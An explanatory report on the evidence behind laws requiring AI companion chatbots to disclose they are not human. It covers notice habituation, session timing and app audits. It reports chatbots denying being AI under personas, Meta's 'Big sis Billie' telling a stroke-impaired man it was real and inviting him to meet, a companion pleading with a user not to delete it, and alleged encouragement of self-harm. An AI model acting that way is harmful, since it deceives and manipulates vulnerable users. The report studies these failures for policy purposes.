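The closest study of repeated chatbot notices tested warnings about the chatbot's replies. For *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that checks each reply from ChatGPT or Claude and puts a small colored marker under it. Users can click the marker to read about any problem, such as an invented fact, flattery, or a claim by the chatbot to have feelings. Forty-five adults who used chatbots for at least an hour a day kept the extension running for two weeks. The extension hid its warnings in the first week and showed them in the second.

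The extension flagged 44% of replies in the second week, so participants saw many warnings. Afterwards, 44 of the 45 said it had made them more aware of potential harms. But they were not significantly more likely to challenge the chatbot, check a claim or ask for sources. They did so after 10.8% of flagged replies when they could see the warnings, compared with 8.7% when they couldn't.

Elangovan and colleagues paid participants up to $40 extra for rating the warnings, which probably made them more attentive. The study also had no group that went without warnings in the second week, so it can't separate the warnings' effect from other changes between the weeks.

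Participants rated 80% of the warnings about overconfidence as helpful, but only 42% of those about human-like language. The difference makes sense, because people can check a confident medical claim once they learn it has no support. Learning that software can't really enjoy rainy days probably tells them nothing new and gives them nothing to check.

Warnings can also make people more trusting of content without one. One participant felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged", and participants reported looking for alternative viewpoints less often in the second week than in the first. A three-hour reminder could similarly lead users to take the rest of the conversation as approved, though nobody has tested this.

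*From Perception to Action* (2026), a much smaller study, found a similar gap between awareness and action. About 11 people used a chatbot that repeatedly told them about its energy use. Over five days their awareness scores rose from 3.3 to 4.4, but their prompts didn't get shorter. Most said they regularly switched to an energy-saving mode, though, which the chatbot offered as a simple choice. A reminder that a chatbot is an AI offers no such choice, although California's 2026 reminder for minors does include a suggestion to take a break.

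### How quickly people stop noticing

Habituation means responding less to a message after seeing it repeatedly. Some of the best evidence for it comes from computer security. For *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) scanned people's brains and tracked their eye movements while they viewed warnings on five consecutive workdays. Attention declined with repetition but partly recovered between days, and it declined less when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

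The researchers then ran a three-week field experiment with the permission warnings that people see when they install phone apps. People who saw the standard warnings heeded them less and less, while those who saw warnings that changed in appearance kept heeding them at a much higher rate.

The overnight recovery suggests that one notice a day could hold attention better than several in one evening. An operator could also vary a reminder's color, layout or wording. But people who see a security warning must decide whether to install the app, and researchers can see whether they heed it. Companion users have nothing to decide when a reminder appears that the chatbot is not human, so they have even less reason to read it.

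Habituation is a bigger problem for reminders meant to break the user's absorption in the conversation than for those meant to prevent deception. A message that people no longer notice can't interrupt them, but a user who has stopped reading the notice by the tenth day can still remember what it said on the first.

Persistent labels are especially easy to overlook. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study of AI disclaimers in finance, medicine and AI-generated content, found evidence of "banner blindness", where people skip standard elements of a page. Some participants who did read the disclaimers saw them as signs of honesty and trusted the system more. A companion chatbot that repeatedly says it is an AI might likewise seem honest.

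Asking people whether they remember a label is a poor test of whether they noticed it, because people in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's unlabeled group falsely remembered seeing one. Eye tracking would be a better test, as would asking about wording that changes from one notice to the next.

Reminders to take a break can also become tedious. In *Wearable AR for Restorative Breaks* (2026), 16 people compared ways of taking a break. They rated a plain break reminder 2.25 for novelty and sustained interest, compared with 5.62 for an interactive story. Some found the reminder monotonous and easy to ignore, and said its countdown made them anxious about time. Operators could make break reminders more entertaining, but that might keep people in the app.

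### The interruption and the words

A message that appears during an activity can make people pause, tell them something new, or both. Online gambling is a useful comparison. *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up* (Auer and Griffiths, 2015) examined a site that showed players a message after 1,000 consecutive slot games. A simple version told them how many games they had played. An enhanced version added that few people play that many and that playing longer doesn't improve the chance of winning.

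Auer and Griffiths compared 800,000 gambling sessions under each version of the message. Of the players who received the simple message, 0.67% stopped, compared with 1.39% of those who received the enhanced one. The extra information roughly doubled the share of players who stopped, but more than 98% kept playing with either message.

An identity reminder would interrupt a companion user just as the message interrupted the gamblers, but it would usually give them less new information. Even the simple gambling message included a count that players might have lost track of. Gamblers also risk money with every game, so they have a reason to stop that many companion users lack. The study measured only whether people stopped right away, so its results don't rule out effects on later play.

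Interruptions can have a much larger effect when people want to cut down. *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen, 2023) examines an app that makes users wait briefly before opening a distracting app and then asks whether they still want to. The 280 users in the study changed their minds 36% of the time. In a follow-up experiment, the option to back out had the strongest effect. The delay also helped, but a message encouraging people to think about what they were doing did not.

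Those users had chosen to install the app, and its prompt appeared before they started scrolling. A reminder in a companion app appears mid-conversation to people who never asked for it. TikTok's time-limit prompt for teenagers is a closer comparison. NPR reported in October 2024 that, according to internal documents quoted in a Kentucky lawsuit, TikTok found that the 60-minute prompt reduced average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. Teenagers could override it and keep watching.

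Limits that people choose seem to work better. In *Digital Addiction*, an experiment with about 2,000 Americans, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) gave some participants a tool for setting their own daily limits on apps such as Facebook and YouTube, and their use fell by about 16%. California's coming limits for children will be harder to override than TikTok's prompt, but the children won't have chosen them.

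Interruptions can also change how people use a chatbot even if they don't mention what it is. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, had 24 people do short writing tasks with six chatbots deliberately made awkward to use. One hid its reply and revealed it for only 15 seconds at a time. Another made users draft their own answer before it responded. All six made the tasks slower and harder, and made people feel that the writing was more their own.

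Chen and Gero found that the extra effort helped when it went into the task but got in the way when it went into managing the interface. They had also tried withholding replies for longer, but dropped the idea because it risked feeling like a punishment in a quick exchange of messages. Their review of earlier social media research describes the same trade-off, with delays and time limits reducing mindless scrolling but annoying people.

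None of these studies measured attachment to a companion, but they suggest that if a reminder changes what an informed user does, the pause probably matters more than the words "not human". A message such as "You have been chatting for an hour. Stop here for tonight?" would also give the user a fact they may not know and an easy way to stop. The words "not human" are more likely to matter for users who are confused about what the companion is.

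### The arithmetic of a three-hour rule

A reminder also has to appear before it can work. Of two people heavily involved with a companion chatbot, one might chat for 20 minutes every two hours from 8 a.m., eight times a day (160 minutes), while the other chats from 7 p.m. to 11 p.m. without a break. The table shows how different rules would affect them if the timer for continuous use restarts with each new session.

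| Rule | Eight 20-minute sessions | One four-hour session |
|---|---|---|
| Notice at the start of every session | 8 notices | 1 notice |
| Reminder every three hours of continuous use | None | 1 reminder, at 10 p.m. |
| Reminder every 30 minutes of continuous use | None | 7 reminders before the end |
| Reminder after each hour of total use that day | 2 reminders | 3 reminders before the end |
| One-hour limit on each session | No effect | Stops the session at 8 p.m. |
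| Two-hour limit on each day | Stops use after the sixth session | Stops the session at 9 p.m. |

Cutting the interval from three hours to 30 minutes gives the evening user seven reminders instead of one, but the all-day user still gets none. A one-hour session limit also misses the all-day user. Counting total use over the day would reach both users, and total use is no harder for an operator to measure.

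The result also depends on when a new session begins. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026), a field experiment on a chatbot platform, counted a new session after 30 minutes of inactivity, then checked its results with cut-offs of 60 and 90 minutes. If the all-day user takes 45-minute breaks between sessions, a 30-minute cut-off produces eight short sessions and no timed reminders. With a 60-minute cut-off, the same messages form a single interaction of almost eight hours, and a three-hour rule would require two reminders.

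In the same experiment, giving the chatbot a relational persona increased the number of sessions by about 7% and total time by about 11%, using the longer cut-offs. Part of the persona's effect was therefore that people came back more often, which a timer for continuous use doesn't measure.

Data on real use suggest few people would see a three-hour reminder. Participants in the ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, though most had never used a companion chatbot.

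*Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth* (Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues, 2026) analyzed logs from a parental monitoring app on the devices of 6,488 children aged 4 to 17. Of the 2,072 who used AI apps, the typical child spent about 11 seconds a day on them, averaged over the whole period. The heaviest user averaged 172.5 minutes a day, and the highest weekend average was 286 minutes.

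These figures mostly count time spent typing, so they leave out much of the time children spent reading replies. If the heaviest user typed for half of each conversation, that user's true average would be nearly six hours a day. The logs are also from 2024 and 2025, and most of the children used ChatGPT rather than a companion app. Daily totals don't show how long any one session lasted.

Figures for time spent on companion apps differ widely. The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* reports that Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, put average use at 80 minutes a day. FoxData's *Character.AI Enters AI Microdrama Market* estimates only 8 to 9 minutes a day in April 2026, in about three sessions of roughly three minutes each. The figures may cover different periods and different kinds of user, and FoxData was promoting its own analytics service.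 On either figure, the average user would never reach three hours. A one-hour limit would affect someone who chats for 80 minutes in one sitting, but not someone who chats for three minutes at a time.

Average use is a poor guide to the small group of users legislators worry about most, and use is growing. The analytics firm Apptopia estimated that 10% of people using the ChatGPT app on a given day in June 2025 spent at least 30 minutes on it, up from 3% a year earlier. Operators could easily calculate how many of their users reach one, two or three hours without a break, and a regulator could ask for those numbers before deciding how often the notice must repeat.

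### Long sessions or frequent ones

A timer for continuous use is based on the assumption that long sessions are a good sign of dependence. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. The 74 who considered themselves dependent typically used chatbots several times a day, while the others used them several times a week. The dependent group's use had also grown more. Session length didn't clearly differ between the groups, and Milton and colleagues contrast this with companion laws that focus on long sessions.

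The study used a strict threshold for a difference, so it could have missed a moderate one. It also examined a different kind of dependence from the one that companion laws address. Only five of the 74 people studied used chatbots for companionship, and many described relying on them for schoolwork or decisions.

*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* offers some evidence on the other side. In its survey of 404 people, those who reported longer sessions also tended to report more problematic use, which was associated with greater loneliness. But a single survey can't show whether long sessions make people lonely or lonely people stay longer. Both studies are compatible with a rule that counts how often people return as well as how long they stay.

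### Notices triggered by the conversation

Some researchers would base reminders on what the conversation is about instead of how much time has passed. Frei and Sparzynski suggest that lawmakers consider limiting periodic reminders to emotional or intimate conversations, to preserve some of the benefits of a human-like companion. A user would see a reminder after telling the companion that they love it, but not after asking for a pasta recipe.

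*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that chatbots notify users when a conversation shifts from a task to emotional support. It argues that people often get emotional support from general assistants without seeking it. For example, someone asks for help with a tense email to a colleague, mentions how upset they are, gets a kind reply and says more. A notice at that point could tell the user something they hadn't realized, whereas "This is an AI" would not.

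Their main evidence is a further analysis of the trial by Fang and colleagues. Among people who discussed personal topics with ChatGPT, the preference for talking to a human about personal issues fell by 10.3% over four weeks, and the preference for talking to an AI rose by 11.6%. Preferences barely changed among those who discussed impersonal topics. The topics probably caused the difference, because the researchers assigned them at random.

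That change was in people's stated preferences, and it was not accompanied by greater dependence. Nobody has tested whether a notice would have prevented it. Shi and colleagues also propose that operators warn new users that the chatbot may come to affect where they turn for support. This would be new information for most people, and operators could provide it without having to detect anything first.

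Detecting the right moment is difficult even for people. Elangovan and colleagues tested their best detector against their own labels for 100 conversations. On whether a conversation contained any problem, the detector matched their labels in 75% of conversations, slightly more than an independent person did (71%). It matched the exact categories of problem in only 51%, compared with 45% for the person. Emotional support may be easier to recognize than some of those categories, but it has no clear starting point.

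Even a much better detector would often flag the wrong conversations on a general assistant, because emotional conversations are rare there. Shi and colleagues put them at about 3% of interactions on platforms such as ChatGPT and Claude. Suppose a detector catches 90% of emotional conversations and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. In 1,000 conversations, it would correctly flag 27 of the 30 emotional ones and wrongly flag 97 others. Nearly four in five notices would be mistakes, and users would soon learn to ignore them.

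If most conversations on a companion app are emotional, however, a notice triggered by emotional content appears almost constantly, and users get used to it just as quickly. The operator would need a narrower trigger, such as a user asking whether the companion is real or saying that they have stopped seeing friends. The European Commission already expects a new notice when a user seems confused about whether they are talking to an AI. That trigger is easier to justify than emotion alone, because the notice tells the user something they appear not to know.

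A reminder triggered by emotion will also tend to appear when people are most vulnerable. In the chats that Nguyen and colleagues analyzed, users expressed dependence after they had described their problems and received support. One user, who seemed to have no one else to turn to, wrote to the companion, "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI". A detector could easily pick out that message, but an identity reminder would only repeat what the user already knew and was unhappy about. It would be more useful to name a friend to call or a support service. Shi and colleagues similarly propose periodic prompts to share the same concern with a friend, a relative or a professional.

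Operators could instead wait for a natural pause. *Designing for the Moment* (2026), a study of one-minute digital interventions, cites research showing that interruptions feel less disruptive when they come at a break in an activity. In a companion app, that could mean showing the notice when the user says goodnight or just before the next conversation begins. A notice at goodnight would be gentler than one in the middle of a confession, and it would support the user's decision to leave, which some companion apps try to talk users out of. But it would come too late to shorten that conversation, so if reminders work mainly by interrupting people, goodnight may be the least effective time to show one.

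## What happens in deployed products

In a commercial app, unlike in most of the experiments, the operator decides how prominent the notice is, and the chatbot can later contradict it.

*Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) includes screenshots of Character.AI and Anthropic's Claude taken in January 2026. Both chat screens had a persistent label in small type, and Character.AI's read "This is A.I." The paper suggests that companies may deliberately keep such labels unobtrusive to preserve the user's immersion while technically meeting transparency rules. It didn't measure how many users notice the labels. No public audit seems to have checked whether companion apps show New York's notices at the required times, although a regulator could do so by opening an app and chatting for a little over three hours.

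### Five companion apps

*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort et al., 2026) examined five of the most popular companion apps, Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. In November 2025, a researcher followed the same three-stage script on each app, first opening an account and creating a character, then trying every feature, and finally buying a subscription and going through the steps to cancel it. The researcher also left each app alone for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what notifications arrived. For the second and third stages, two team members independently reviewed each app's recordings and noted what they saw.

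They recorded 276 dark patterns, which are design choices that benefit the company and go against the user's interests. A typical one was a large "subscribe" button next to a tiny "X" for declining. They also recorded 171 instances of anthropomorphic design. Over a third of these implied that the character had emotions, desires or other internal states, and about a quarter presented it as able to act in the physical world, for example by going out for coffee.

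Some of these features contradict an identity disclosure without the chatbot claiming to be human. Replika has a diary of what the character "did" and "thought" while the user was away. Paradot's character profiles list a job and a home city. When the researcher told Nomi's character that they were going to delete the app, it replied, "Wait, please don't go!" and said it would miss them deeply. Of the 171 instances, 67 were in the app's interface, 84 were in text or images that the AI generated, and 20 were unclear. A rule about what a chatbot may say would cover the generated text more easily than the interface.

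Linky lets users chat with other people as well as with AI characters, and it sends dozens of notifications a day. The researchers sometimes couldn't tell whether a message came from a person or an AI. Users could therefore be deceived about who is messaging them, even in an app that advertises AI companions. A general notice that the app uses AI wouldn't prevent this, so each AI character would need its own label.

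Rauh and colleagues didn't report how often the apps disclosed that their characters were AI. They used the apps before the EU's disclosure rule applied, so their audit doesn't test compliance with it. They doubt that a single notice is enough, because the apps' business model depends on long, frequent and intimate conversations. That is a judgment about the design, because the study had no users and so couldn't measure reactions to a notice. The audit covers only a new user's first experience of each app, and its counts partly reflect how many screens an app has.

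### Chatbots that deny being AI

A user who doubts a label, or never saw one, can ask the chatbot if it is a bot. Whether it answers honestly depends heavily on the operator's instructions.

Gausen and colleagues asked six language models 20 versions of a question such as "Are you a human?" With the instruction "You are a helpful assistant", most of the models disclosed that they were AI almost every time. With a simple persona, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, most disclosed it less than half the time. One reply was "No, I'm Marcus—just a regular guy." When the instructions told the models never to say they were AI, all six disclosed it less than 1.5% of the time. Adding a rule to always disclose when asked raised the rate, but it stayed below 25%.

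The result for Jane is the most worrying for companion apps, because these apps give their chatbots a name, an age and a personality. An operator's chatbot could deny being AI even if the operator never asked it to.

*RealityTest* (2026), a larger test from the UK AI Security Institute, used questions collected from 784 participants in 49 countries. Participants were given descriptions of ambiguous conversations and asked what they would say next to find out whether they were talking to an AI. The researchers then put the most direct of these questions to 17 text models and 6 speech models, each playing a role such as a bank's customer-service agent or an AI companion. None of the roles came with instructions about disclosure.

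The text models admitted to being AI between 8% and 92% of the time, and the speech models between 10% and 57%. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate, while Google's models were among the lowest. OpenAI's GPT-4o admitted it 13% of the time and its GPT-5.1 86%, so the company behind a chatbot doesn't reliably predict how it will answer. The wording of the question mattered even more than the choice of model.

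The researchers then varied the instructions for the models that had done best.

| Instructions | How often the best models admitted to being AI |
|---|---|
| No role | 75–91% |
| A role, with nothing about disclosure | 52–78% |
| A role, plus "Always stay in character." | Lower again |
| A role, plus "Never say you are AI." | 3–27% |

Longer conversations had no consistent effect on honesty. After 20 turns, the same model might be much more honest in one scenario and much less honest in another.

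Models also often fail to mention that they are AI when nobody asks directly. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025), researchers asked models about their expertise. Models with no assigned profession mentioned that they were AI in at least 99.8% of responses. Models assigned a profession did so in 36.2% of responses on average, ranging from 24.0% for a neurosurgeon to 60.1% for a financial advisor. Users who ask a supposed neurosurgeon about its training probably have more at stake than most.

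These results weaken the case for relying on users to ask. In *RealityTest*, only 31% of people's questions were directly about identity. People also asked about the speaker's life ("Are you married?") or proposed a video call, and 37% of responses didn't test the speaker's identity at all. People were less direct in dating scenarios, probably because the question could offend a real match. If 31 of 100 unsure users asked directly and the chatbot answered honestly 65% of the time, only about 20 would get a truthful answer by asking directly, though an indirect question might occasionally produce one too.

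Still, a truthful answer on request is useful because it reaches users when they are in doubt. Gausen and colleagues recommend training it into the model, so that operators can't remove it as easily as a label. They distinguish "Are you a human?", which a chatbot should always answer honestly, from "Are you my girlfriend?", which it could answer in character. A companion chatbot could therefore keep its persona without deceiving anyone about what it is.

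All three studies tested language models under instructions the researchers wrote. Companion apps add their own instructions and filters, which could make the answers better or worse. Developers also replace their models often, so scores for particular models soon go out of date. A regulator could test the apps themselves the same way, but would need to vary the wording of the question to get a reliable result.

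### Sewell Setzer

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, many with a chatbot playing a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother sued the company. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the suit alleged that the company's chatbots fostered an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship with him, reinforced his suicidal thoughts and contributed to his death.

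The New York Times reported in October 2024 that a message above his chats reminded users that everything the characters said was made up. It also reported that he knew the character wasn't a real person. If so, he had the information a disclosure law would have given him and still became deeply attached. But the message was about whether the characters' words were true. It didn't plainly state that a computer had produced them or explain that the character couldn't love him back.

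A Character.AI spokesperson said the company prominently informs users that its characters aren't real people. The mother's claims about what caused the death remain allegations. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports settlements in five wrongful-death cases involving companion platforms, but a settlement ends a case without a finding about the cause.

### Thongbue Wongbandue

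The second case is mainly about identity deception. The Reuters report *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, August 2025) describes it in detail, using a transcript that the man's family shared. The man, Thongbue Wongbandue, was a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey who had never fully recovered mentally from a stroke. He had recently gotten lost in his own neighborhood, and his wife had booked him a dementia screening.

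He began chatting on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a persona that Meta had created. A line at the top of the conversation stated that AI generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" also appeared in smaller type beneath the character's name. The profile picture had a blue check mark next to it, which Meta uses to signal that a profile is authentic.

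The chatbot flirted with him, told him it had feelings for him and suggested meeting in person. He repeatedly asked whether it was real. It answered, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" and then gave him an address and a door code in New York City. On March 25, 2025, despite his family's efforts to stop him, he set off for the train with a suitcase. He fell near a parking lot, injured his head and neck, and died three days later.

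Wongbandue had something close to both an up-front notice and a persistent label, but it is less clear that he took in either. His questions to the chatbot suggest that he was unsure whether it was real, and it falsely told him that it was. His daughter told Reuters that he would probably have been deterred if it hadn't claimed to be real. She can't know that, but the false answers removed his best chance of learning the truth.

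A reminder every three hours would probably have made no difference. The transcript is only about a thousand words long, so he may never have chatted for three hours without a break. An honest answer when he asked would have come at a much better time. Most of the new American bans on claiming to be human wouldn't help someone like him either, because they protect only minors.

Reuters obtained Meta's internal standards for chatbot behavior, which ran to more than 200 pages and placed no restriction on replies like this one, in which a bot tells a user it is a real person. Four months after the death, Big sis Billie and other Meta personas still told a Reuters reporter that they were real. Meta declined to comment on the death or explain why it allowed such claims.

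The two cases show that a label can fail even when it is on the screen, and they suggest that it can fail in different ways. Setzer apparently knew the chatbot was an AI and was attached anyway, while Wongbandue seems to have believed the chatbot over the label. The cases don't show how often either happens, because journalists and courts hear about people who came to harm, not about people who read the label, realized their mistake and closed the app.

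### Enforcement since November 2025

New York's Article 47 has been in force for 13 months and California's SB 243 for 11. Web searches found no lawsuit under either, though they could have missed a recent or minor one. SB 243 has no civil penalties, as the legal newspaper Daily Journal points out, so its enforcement depends on injured people suing.

State attorneys general have acted mostly under older laws. In December 2025, 42 of them sent 13 technology companies the letter that California's legislators later cited. The attorneys general raised concerns about chatbots' sexual conversations with children, encouragement of self-harm, and delusional or excessively flattering replies. They asked for written responses by January 16, 2026, according to Morristown Minute.

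Kentucky sued Character.AI's maker in January, before that deadline. The case was the first state action against an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026), the state accuses the company of marketing the product as safe for young users while exposing them to sexual content, self-harm material and manipulation. It also alleges that some chatbots called themselves psychologists, therapists or doctors and gave minors mental health advice. Kentucky is seeking $2,000 for each willful violation.

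In October 2026, at least eight states, including Iowa, Arizona and Montana, sued OpenAI (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). The states allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to harm themselves or others. Their claims rely on state consumer-protection laws (AsiaOne, *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children*, 2026).

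That same month, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy of Character.AI's maker. They worried that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary restrictions on what minors could do on the service.

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's maker, to provide information about their companion chatbots. The FTC asked, among other things, how they use disclosures to inform users. Mills also mentions a 67-page complaint to the FTC about companion platforms. Outside groups can file such complaints, and a filing doesn't mean the FTC has found a violation.

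The state lawsuits concern what chatbots told people and how companies advertised them, and none appears to depend on a missing notice. Consumer-protection law suits these claims better because it covers more kinds of harm and is available in states such as Kentucky that have no companion-chatbot law. The record so far therefore provides little evidence of whether operators show the required notices and no evidence of whether the notices work.

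### Comparing users before and after a law

No study seems to have compared users of companion chatbots before and after one of these laws took effect. In The State News' *AI companion chatbots regulations are being reevaluated as they expand* (2026), Campos-Castillo called for much more evidence on how attachment to chatbots develops into behavioral problems.

A simple before-and-after comparison in one state would be hard to interpret because so much else is changing. In September 2026, according to CalMatters, Newsom signed 13 bills on children's online safety, including one against "addictive" social media features. Meta had recently agreed in a settlement to stop sending underage users notifications during school hours. If teenagers in California spend less time with companions in 2027, any of these changes could be part of the reason. Teenagers who lose access to their usual social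 media feeds might also spend more time with chatbots.

The nine state laws that take effect in 2027 offer better evidence, unless they all start on the same day, because a state whose law starts later can serve as a comparison for one whose law starts earlier. Suppose State A's law begins in January and State B's in July. The invented figures below show average weekly hours on companion apps.

| | Fall 2026 | Spring 2027 | Change |
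|---|---|---|---|
| State A (law in force from January) | 10.0 | 9.0 | −1.0 |
| State B (no law until July) | 9.0 | 8.6 | −0.4 |

Use fell by an hour a week in State A after its law began, and by 0.4 hours in State B, which had no law yet, so 0.6 hours is a better estimate of the law's effect than the full hour. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that use in the two states would have changed by the same amount without the law. Researchers can't prove that, but they can check whether the states followed similar trends in the months beforehand, and whether use in State B drops once its own law begins. A drop after each start date would be much harder to explain by coincidence.

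Operators could spoil the comparison by introducing a notice nationwide when the first state's law takes effect, since one version of an app is cheaper to run than several. The laws also bundle notices with other measures, so a change among minors might come from limits on sexual content or manipulation instead of the notice. Adults are the better group to study, because most states require little more for them than disclosure and a procedure for suicidal users. Researchers could compare adults in states that require repeated reminders with adults in states that require only an up-front notice.

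They would need the following data:

- the user's state and age group
- when each notice appeared, and its wording
- the start and end of every session, including on days with many short ones
- repeated survey answers from the same people about attachment, loss of control and time spent with others
- whether those people believe they are talking to an AI

Operators have the first three, though some don't know their users' ages. The survey answers have to come from users, and the first round must take place before a law takes effect, which means December 2026 for a law that begins on January 1, 2027.

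The study should also focus on people who will see the reminders. Suppose a three-hour reminder reduces dependence by 0.3 standard deviations among those who see it, but only 5% of users ever chat for that long. Averaged over all users, the effect would be 0.015 standard deviations, and detecting it would take about 70,000 people in each group. If researchers instead recruited only people who regularly had three-hour sessions before the law, about 175 in each group would be enough in principle. The real number would be higher because people in the same state are exposed to the same news and app changes.

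Researchers could use operators' logs, without a survey, to test whether reminders get people to stop chatting. Among conversations still going after 2 hours and 55 minutes, they could compare how many end within the next ten minutes in New York, where a reminder is due at the three-hour mark, and in states that don't require one. A clear difference would indicate that the reminder gets people to stop, but it wouldn't show whether they felt less attached or came back half an hour later.

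### What California's reports will count

California's Office of Suicide Prevention will post data from the annual reports that SB 243 requires operators to file from July 2027, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. The only figure each operator must report is the number of times it referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year.

The number of referrals is a poor measure of attachment. Someone can depend heavily on a companion without ever mentioning suicide, and someone in crisis may have opened the app for the first time that evening. The number is also an unreliable measure of distress. If an operator made 10,000 referrals one year and 15,000 the next, its users might be in more distress, it might have 50% more users, or its detection software might have improved. The required figures don't include the number of users, so readers can't use them to calculate a rate.

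The reports also can't include identifiers or personal information about users, according to the California Assembly. This protects people who have confided something private, but it means nobody can use the reports to follow the same person over time or check whether people who saw more reminders did better. The first reports will cover 2026, when SB 243 was already in force, so they won't include a year without the law for comparison.
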